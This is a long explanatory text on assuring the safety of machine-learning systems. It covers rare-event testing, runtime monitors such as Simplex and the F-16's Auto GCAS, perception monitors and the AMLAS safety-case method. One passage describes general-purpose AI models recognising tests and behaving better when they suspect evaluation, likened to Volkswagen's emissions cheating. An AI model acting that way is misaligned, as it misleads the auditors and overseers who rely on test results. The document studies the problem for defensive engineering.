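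The method works badly if the testers are wrong about what is dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on one ordinary journey in 500,000 because low sun blinds the camera. The true rate is then three per million. The 10,000 simulated journeys without a cut-in have only a 2% chance of including such a crash, so the testers will nearly always report one per million. If they do see one, it counts as 2 instead of 0.0002, and the estimate jumps to about 100 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but a developer usually has only one result.

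Liu and colleagues choose the dangerous situations automatically. At each moment, their program finds the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash, using a model of how a human driver would respond in place of the automated car. It makes that vehicle's risky manoeuvres more frequent and leaves the other vehicles unchanged. It then corrects for the added risk by multiplying together the corrections from each moment of the journey. The method suits an automated car with the same weaknesses as a human driver well, but may not suit one with unusual weaknesses, such as trouble with low sun.

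Good sampling methods can save more simulation runs as failures become rarer. According to *Safe Start* (2026), plain simulation of a very rare event will usually estimate its probability as zero, whereas in favourable cases the number of runs that good sampling methods need grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Going from one in a million to one in a billion would then take about 50% more runs, instead of 1,000 times as many. In a cruise-control example with a failure probability of 0.8%, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) found that the error fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Plain sampling needs 100 times as many runs to reduce the error by a factor of ten.

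*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare actions by AI agents. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings the researchers could check best. They could compare their results with independent estimates of the true probabilities, which the developer of a new vehicle does not have.

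### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail, rather than estimating how often it fails. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use of the method to find the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied these methods to the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used simple academic driving models, one of which crashed in 40% of the researchers' random simulations. The commercial software did not crash in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours. By the 3/p rule, its crash rate in this scenario is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence,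 provided the random runs were realistic.

In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck while a search program adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for choosing likelier errors and penalises it if the run ends without a collision, more heavily if the vehicles stayed far apart. After training, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, produced nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each.

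The method that uses fewer resources is not clearly better, because its collisions were much alike and most depended on sequences of errors that would almost never occur under the assumed sensor noise. The second method found collisions that were more varied and far more likely, but four of its nine were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could react. The researchers blamed the planner for the other five.

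Both programs were searching for crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate. The assumed noise was also a limit that the sensors are supposed to stay within, not a measurement from real sensors. The results are most useful to the engineers fixing the planner. Unlikely failures also matter in a military system, because an enemy may cause them deliberately.

### Real hardware in a simulated world

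A simulation on an office computer cannot show whether the vehicle's computer will overheat or respond too late. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real computer, and sometimes the real sensors and brakes, to a simulator that models the vehicle's surroundings. The simulator sends sensor signals, the computer responds with steering and braking commands, and the simulator calculates where the vehicle goes next.

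Tests that include the real hardware have to run at its normal speed, so they are more realistic than pure simulation but save little time. One test rig running all year without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that failures occur less than once in about 2,900 hours. Engineers therefore use simulation to find the interesting cases and repeat those on the hardware.

The Michigan researchers went further by testing a whole car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes laps of the Mcity track by a car running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The surrounding traffic was simulated, which avoids the danger and expense of using many real vehicles. The car got into a variety of crashes "consistent with the simulation testing results". This agreement is encouraging, but several laps can show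 only that the same kinds of crash occur on the track as in simulation, not that they occur equally often.

### Why a simulator needs its own validation

Computing is now cheap enough for developers to simulate billions of miles of driving. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and accepted that this makes very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated environment is right and whether the program that checks each run can recognise a failure. For example, a program that counts only collisions would pass a car that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres.

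Engineers measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same test in both. They can compare the vehicle's path moment by moment, the share of objects the detector finds in real and simulated images, and whether the run passes or fails. Small errors matter most in close cases. A car braking from 50 km/h stops in 12.1 metres at 8 m/s² and in 12.7 metres at 7.6 m/s². A simulator whose brakes are 5% too strong could therefore show a near miss where a real car would hit someone. Programs that search for failures spend much of their time on close cases, where a simulator is least reliable.

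Engineers can compare a simulator with reality on only a limited number of tests. If they repeat 200 randomly chosen track tests in the simulator and get the same pass or fail result every time, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that the two disagree in fewer than 1.5% of cases. The simulator could still miss real failures at up to about that rate, so even a billion simulated runs without a failure would support only a failure rate below about 1.5% per scenario. To support a lower rate, engineers have to validate the parts of the simulator separately, for instance by checking the brake model against measured stopping distances, and then argue that small errors in the parts do not add up to a large one.

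Simulators can also disagree with each other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired fast, simple simulators with slower ones that model sensors and physics in more detail. A scenario could pass in one and fail in the other. The researchers trained a program to predict when the two would agree, and used the slow simulator only for the remaining scenarios. In the same amount of time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. The researchers confirmed all these failures in the slow simulator, but they treated its results as correct and did not check the failures on a real car.

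Simulated human behaviour is harder to validate than simulated braking. Liu and colleagues fit their traffic model to recordings of real driving and give each driver a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They adjust the human error rates until the simulated crashes match real statistics for each crash type. However, different mixtures of errors could produce the same totals, and people may drive differently around a car with nobody in it. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), the other driver in a generated crash scenario may also stay aggressive throughout and never make an emergency manoeuvre, so the automated car is blamed for a collision that a real driver would have helped to prevent.

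### When use differs from the test

All of these calculations assume that the system behaves in use as it did under test. Strigini concedes that this is normally wrong for cars, because the vehicles and their surroundings change. Strigini still considers the calculations useful because they show how far a claim exceeds the evidence even under the best possible conditions.

Software updates are the most obvious problem. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.8 million miles in a month. If the developer changes the software every month and each version needs its own evidence of safety, a month without a death shows only that the fatality rate is less than about 150 times that of human drivers.

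Discarding all earlier test evidence after every change is too strict if that evidence is still relevant. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it still counts after a move to a new city or a new version of the software. Suppose the cars have driven the 69 million miles that were enough in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further testing. At 99% certainty they need another 19 million miles, and at 80% another 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the developer's 90% confidence in its cars applied to the first city and carries over only as far as the assessor believes the two cities are alike.

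*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which driving moves from winter to summer in the same city. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet.

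A system can also behave differently because it detects the test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A frozen runway detector has no such program, but it may respond to peculiarities of simulated images. General-purpose AI models, which developers train on vast amounts of text, can recognise a test without being programmed to.

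If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, good test results are harder to interpret. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests without a failure. By the 3/p rule, this supports a claim that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. But if it suspected a test in 95% of them, only the other 150 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they support a claim of at most 2% for its failure rate in that condition.

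Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real work, for instance by using records of actual tasks, but they must then show that the model no longer detects the difference. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes audits before deployment as one form of oversight, alongside monitoring in operation and investigation after incidents. Operators depend more on monitoring when audits can reveal less about a model's behaviour in use.

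## How runtime monitors and fallback systems limit harm

Testing and proof miss some dangerous outputs, so developers often add a runtime monitor that can step in while the system is operating. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them while they were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

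### The Simplex pattern

A Simplex system contains a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers trust, and a monitor with a switch between them. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from that state.
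4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command instead.

The monitor does not rely on information about how the learned controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can therefore change the controller without verifying the safety layer again.

Engineers can carry out the third step in two ways. They can calculate the safe states in advance and store them, which makes the check quick. For a complicated vehicle, however, the calculation may be impossible or may exclude many safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state at each check. This takes more onboard computing power, and the forecast becomes less accurate further into the future.

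The fallback is usually simple enough to verify before use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. In their design, the fallback proposes a complete escape plan and the monitor tests it. If the fallback cannot find a safe new plan, the system follows the last one that passed, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

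Designers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. In traditional Simplex it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Returning control as soon as the danger passes can make the system switch rapidly between controllers, which wears out its moving parts. Many designs therefore wait for a separate release condition. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller after it has triggered a switch. Such retraining would be hard to certify for aircraft while approvals cover only frozen models.

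### Why the switch must come early

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, but it is already outside the region because braking cannot prevent a crash.

If the fallback is to brake at a rate a, a car at speed v is recoverable when its distance from the wall is at least v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that switches to the fallback at 25 metres will still let the car crash, because the brakes don't take hold immediately. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to take hold, and the learned controller is accelerating at 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers 8.2 metres and reaches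 21.2 metres per second before it starts to slow down, then hits the wall at about 48 km/h.

Engineers therefore shrink the region by a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate this margin from the fastest possible change in the system's state and the time between checks. In this example, the car travels 8.2 metres during the delay and needs 28.1 metres to brake from the higher speed, so the switch must happen at least 36.3 metres from the wall.

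The calculation also depends on the road surface. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², the switch must happen at 64 metres. A monitor set for dry roads would then act 28 metres too late, while one set permanently for wet roads would interrupt many safe manoeuvres on dry ones. Even a simple monitor may therefore need a good estimate of a quantity that is hard to measure, such as grip.

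### ASTM F3269

In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, a standard that applies the pattern to unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition also allows designs that adjust a command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues see such standards as a near-term way to certify controllers that cannot meet conventional software rules. A British military aviation notice also favours this kind of architecture.

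F3269 allows for several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might pull the aircraft up from the ground and into forbidden airspace. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this design costs much more and takes longer to develop.

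### Calculating the remaining risk

If every dangerous output that gets through causes an accident, the accident rate is:

accident rate = rate of dangerous outputs × probability that the monitor or fallback fails when one occurs

Suppose a learned controller produces a dangerous output once every 1,000 hours. The monitor misses one in 1,000 of these outputs, and the fallback fails one in 1,000 times that the monitor triggers it. One or the other therefore fails for about 2 in 1,000 dangerous outputs, which gives about one accident every 500,000 hours.

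This makes testing much easier. Testers would need 1.5 million failure-free hours to support that accident rate directly with 95% confidence. To support the safety layer's failure rate of 2 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they can inject 1,500 dangerous outputs and check that the layer handles all of them, provided the injected outputs resemble real ones.

The accident rate still depends on the learned controller. If a retrained version produces dangerous outputs ten times as often, accidents also become ten times as frequent, even though the monitor is unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a safety layer does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

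The calculation can be badly wrong if the same cause makes both the learned component and the monitor fail. Suppose fog is present for only 1% of operating hours, but half of the dangerous outputs occur in it because the learned component relies on a camera. If the monitor also relies on a camera and fog blinds it, it works 99% of the time but misses half of the dangerous outputs. The accident rate rises to about one in 2,000 hours, 250 times the earlier figure. Improving the monitor in clear air would make almost no difference.

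Engineers can also monitor for the shared cause directly. If a separate visibility sensor detects fog 99 times out of 100 and hands over to the fallback, and the fallback works as well in fog as in clear air, the rate falls to roughly one in 150,000 hours. This is a large improvement, but the method works only for causes that somebody has thought of.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest operational evidence for this kind of safety layer comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors the flying of human pilots and entered service in 2014. Before then, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths had occurred when the pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after passing out in a hard turn or becoming disoriented.

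Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. Before the system entered service, testers completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

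In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In a 2021 account, the US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, reported that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 and 13. The counts probably differ because they were made at different times. AFRL also says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. This figure cannot be checked from the saves alone, because they do not include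 the crashes the system failed to prevent.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first requirement matters because a safety layer can cause a crash, as happened with the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Auto GCAS will not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed.

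The second requirement kept pilots from switching the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

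The record shows that a monitor and fallback can save lives in ordinary service, but Auto GCAS has an unusually easy monitoring task because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance. A related system that also prevents mid-air collisions flew successfully in tests in 2017, but in 2021 AFRL reported that it still could not enter service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

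A navigation failure in cloud can disorient a pilot and at the same time remove the protection of Auto GCAS, which must not act on bad data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that an F-16 crashed off South Korea in December 2023 after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather. The pilot ejected safely.

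### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. In December 2022 it began flying under the control of machine-learning algorithms in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Four organisations supplied the algorithms, according to DARPA (2023), and a safety pilot on board could take over from them.

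The aircraft also has an automatic safety layer from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that the team left this system alone when it installed what he called "completely unproven robots". Because the layer was older than the machine-learning pilots and independent of them, engineers could change the algorithms quickly. They made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

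In 2023 the learned pilots fought simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch. That record is impressive but statistically weak. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, it would show only, by the 3/p rule, that a pilot has to intervene in fewer than about one flight in seven. Kohler's figure also covers only the pilots' switch, not automatic safety trips. At 1,200 miles per hour an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so a human pilot is a poor last defence at that range.

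A safety trip ends the experiment, which is acceptable in a test but not in combat. In September 2024 researchers used the X-62A to test a gentler safety layer that blends two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the rule:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The value of λ is near 0 when the aircraft is well inside the recoverable region and rises to 1 at its edge. Suppose the pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees per second while the fallback, a level turn away, calls for 10 degrees per second in the other direction. At λ = 0.5 the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 15 degrees per second, but by λ = 0.9 it is rolling away at 5 degrees per second.

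In these tests, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The safety layer completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft above an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet and outside the forbidden airspace. However, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The mathematical guarantee assumes a simplified aircraft, a point mass with no wind and simple control responses, but the real controls overshot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, and the safety layer activated further from the floor than necessary. The researchers, including Singletary, who runs a company that develops such safety layers, could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control, but chose not to.

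These layers check quantities that ordinary instruments measure, such as altitude, speed and g-force. Later X-62 flights used live infrared images for 27 autonomous intercepts, according to DefenseScoop. Checking altitude does not detect whether a learned component has misread such an image.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One way to monitor perception is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the component was trained on. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A simple score uses the network's confidence in its answer. Other scores measure how far the network's internal response to an image is from its responses to the training images.

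In 2017 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested an improved confidence score on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images caused a false alarm. Their score then missed 4.3% of unfamiliar images from another collection, compared with 34.7% for the simple score.

Those images were fairly easy to tell apart. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, also tested networks that recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the better methods picked out the unfamiliar one about 95% of the time when it was very different, such as a close-up of a texture. They managed only about 80% when it showed an unknown object resembling the known ones. Guessing would score 50%. The harder case is closer to what a train or car will meet, such as a person in an unusual costume.

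A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. At ten images a second, it produces a false alarm about every two seconds. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95.7% of those, only about one alarm in 53 is genuine. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 8,000 three-image sequences if images were independent, but an odd shadow often stays in view for several seconds and can trigger a false alarm in each image.

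A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss errors on familiar ones. If a network correctly handles a new kind of lorry but fails to detect a pedestrian in an ordinary street, the detector would stop the vehicle only for the lorry. A score computed from the network's internal values can also fail on the same inputs as the network. Such detectors are more useful for warning that conditions have left the operational design domain, or are drifting away from the training data, than for checking each output.

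### Two channels on a driverless train

A second perception channel can check the output of the first. A 2022 design for a fully automatic train on open track uses machine learning only for perception and conventional software for braking decisions. For each perception task, such as finding obstacles or reading signals, two channels with separate sensors examine the scene using different methods. The channels might pair a neural network with conventional image processing, or a camera with radar.

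A simple voting program compares the results. If one channel reads a signal as "stop" and the other as "go", the train stops. If both find an obstacle but disagree about its distance, the voter uses the shorter one. If they keep disagreeing about whether there is an obstacle, the voter reports a failure and the train slows down, or stops until a person takes over remotely or on board. Waiting for a lasting disagreement avoids needless stops, but at 100 km/h each second of waiting uses up 28 metres of stopping distance.

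The safety argument is based on multiplying the channels' error rates. If each channel misses one obstacle in 100 and they fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. To try to make the failures independent, designers have the channels recognise an object by different features. For example, one channel might recognise a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

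Two channels that use different methods may still miss the same obstacles, because some obstacles are hard for every method. Suppose 90% of obstacles are easy and neither channel ever misses them, while each channel independently misses one in ten of the rest. Each channel then misses one in 100 obstacles overall, but both miss one in 1,000, ten times the rate expected if all their misses were independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this effect in software. They tested 27 separately written versions of a program, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

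The train's designers planned statistical tests for independence, but their design was a thought experiment without measured error rates. They judged the design certifiable only for freight trains and metros, because the evidence for obstacle detection covered speeds only up to 120 km/h.

### Limits and replies

The hardest objection to monitoring a perception system is that the monitor needs some form of perception too. If a neural network analysing camera images misses a person on the track, a simple monitor can catch the error only by detecting the person some other way. If a simple program could do that reliably, the railway would hardly need the neural network.

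The monitor's task can be easier than the network's because it only has to detect solid objects between the rails, not recognise a person. A laser scanner or radar can do this, and braking for a fallen branch is also right. This approach works well at short range and low speed. It works less well for a train that needs 570 metres to stop, since few laser beams will hit a person that far away, and a rule that brakes for anything solid will also brake for harmless objects.

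An aeroplane cannot safely stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe loiter circle as its fallback. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the circle is about 4.7 kilometres across. The fallback is therefore safe only where that much airspace is clear, and only until fuel runs low. For a military aircraft near enemy missiles, circling predictably may be the most dangerous choice.

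False alarms also disrupt operations. If a fleet of 50 trains runs 15 hours a day and each train brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, the railway has seven or eight false stops a day. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the acceptable rate depends on how serious an interruption is. A lift door can reopen needlessly many times, while a fighter pilot may not tolerate one false recovery. A graded response can reduce the disruption. The 2022 train design first slows gently for a distant obstacle, in case it moves away, and saves the emergency brakes for obstacles that are too close. In war, an enemy who learns what triggers the fallback can set it off with smoke or a decoy and stop the vehicle without firing at it.

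## How an assurance case joins the evidence

Proofs, tests and runtime monitors each support part of the claim that a system is safe. Developers must use an assurance case to show that together they support the whole claim. Engineers usually call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

Older safety standards leave most of this argument unwritten. IEC 61508 has tables of measures for each integrity level, and an auditor checks that the developer applied enough of them. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that such tables can be extended to machine learning, because nobody has stated how effective each measure has to be. A SIL 4 safety function should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks are wrong between one time in 10 and one time in 1,000, even with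 good current practice. The developer of a learned component must therefore argue that the chosen measures are enough for that system.

### A small argument and its weakest step

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in fog". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Context defines the claim's terms and where it applies, and an assumption is something the author relies on without proving it in the case. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. Its supplier has to assume that clothing does not hide the heat, so the factory may have to restrict what its workers wear.

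Most authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a claim divides into smaller ones, and circles, called solutions, hold evidence. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim means its support is still missing.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use a stop-sign detector for a driverless car as their example. One branch of the argument, put into words, runs like this:

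1. The detector meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive. The context is a description of the car and those roads. The assumption is that the car's safety engineers gave the detector the right requirements.
2. One of those requirements is that the detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
3. The detector meets this requirement if its mean average precision is at least 0.90.
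4. The score stays above 0.90 in the rain, fog, glare and dim light that the car will meet.
5. The evidence for fog is a test in which engineers add more and more artificial fog to the images. In an illustrative result, the score falls below 0.90 only when the fog passes level 0.5, which is thicker than the car should normally meet.

The weakest inference is from step 3 to step 2. Average precision summarises how many of a detector's reports are correct as testers lower its threshold and it finds more signs. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with no false reports, but never finds the other 10% at any threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, yet it misses twice as many signs as step 2 allows. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. The step from artificial fog to real fog is also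 doubtful until somebody works out how many metres of visibility level 0.5 corresponds to.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The stop-sign argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The method has six stages, and developers are expected to go back to earlier ones when something fails.

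| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides what the component must do for the whole system to be safe | Safety requirements for the component, written without reference to machine learning |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable performance and robustness | Machine-learning requirements and the results of checking them |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log and validation results |
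| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model, a log of decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Has people outside the development team test the model, with proofs where possible | Verification results and a justification of the data used |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the real system | A log of assumptions, integration test results and plans for monitoring |

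At the end of each stage the team also fills in a GSN pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of the system. Together the six completed patterns form the safety case for the component.

In the first stage, the stop-sign team also requires that fewer than 1% of images produce a report of a nonexistent sign. At ten images a second, a detector just inside that limit would make a false report about every ten seconds. The requirement is therefore safe only if the rest of the car ignores isolated reports, and the team has to record that dependence.

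The third stage is to check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The stop-sign team has German images for a car that will drive in Britain, so it must remove signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it has too few. For verification, the team collects more of the difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog. Because these cases are overrepresented, the verification set can reveal faults but cannot show the average error rate.

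In the last stage, the team repeats the verification on the car's own computer, as in EASA's W-shaped process. Monitoring after deployment matters because the first stage can miss hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The hazard analysis had not included that possibility and had to be revised.

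AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It covers only the learned component, so its argument starts by assuming that the component's requirements are right. Its companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which York researchers published in 2022, deals with that assumption. In SACE's eight stages, engineers first describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios in it, and define how the vehicle should behave to stay safe in those scenarios (the safe operating concept). They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, manage hazardous failures, plan for operation outside the intended context, and verify the whole system.

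Even a perfect detector cannot find a stop sign hidden behind a parked lorry. Engineers working through SACE should treat the hidden sign as a hazardous scenario, and might require the car to slow down at every junction on its map. From the same analysis, they learn how much the car depends on the detector, and so what to require of the detector in the first stage of AMLAS.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

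Companies rarely publish safety cases, so researchers have few complete ones to study. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built largely to write an open safety case for its learned component. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects unlike those in the training data. If the object also passes a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes as hard as it can.

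The operational design domain is narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even so, the team had to produce all 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS required at the time.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The network learned from three of them, developers tested it on two more, and engineers who had not worked on the model verified it on the last three: a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. These are the results on the 208,884 verification images:

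| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The engineers concluded that the component met every requirement, but it does not meet the last one as written. Under that requirement, 99% of the groups must have no more than one miss, but Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% and do not explain the change.

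The anomaly detector brought the network's false detections within the limit, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. Most of the false detections without it were pyramids mistaken for people or poorly drawn boxes around children. Of the correct detections it rejected, 2,546 were of the construction worker, possibly because the training data included no construction workers. In service, SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistake could stop the car from braking for that person at all. The car braked in all eight full-system tests with the construction worker, but four were slight variations on the other four, and even eight separate tests would be weak evidence.

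The full-system tests included 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car braked in every one but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, it slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full 58 km/h. If the car had been decelerating at 8 m/s² within half a second, the impact would have been at about 39 km/h. Borg and colleagues give no reason for the difference. They count both tests as passes because the top requirement is only that the car start braking when a collision is imminent.

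Other parts of the argument are missing or weak. The 93% target comes from a worked example in AMLAS. The team checked that SMIRK could reach it, but this does not show that 93% is safe. In the simulator, all pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all other objects share a simpler one. The case leaves out deliberate attacks and other driver-assistance systems, and has not been adapted to a real car. Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also report that the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which an authority would want to see in a real safety case.

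SMIRK is still valuable because outsiders can find such problems. The published tables show both the loss of the construction worker and the changed limit.

### Patterns for newer AI systems

Some recent driving systems combine vision and language, so a passenger can tell the car to overtake or turn around. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose two GSN patterns for them. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Both patterns divide the claim by situation, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and deadly in another. Yu and colleagues list nine situations, including being at an intersection, changing lanes and reversing.

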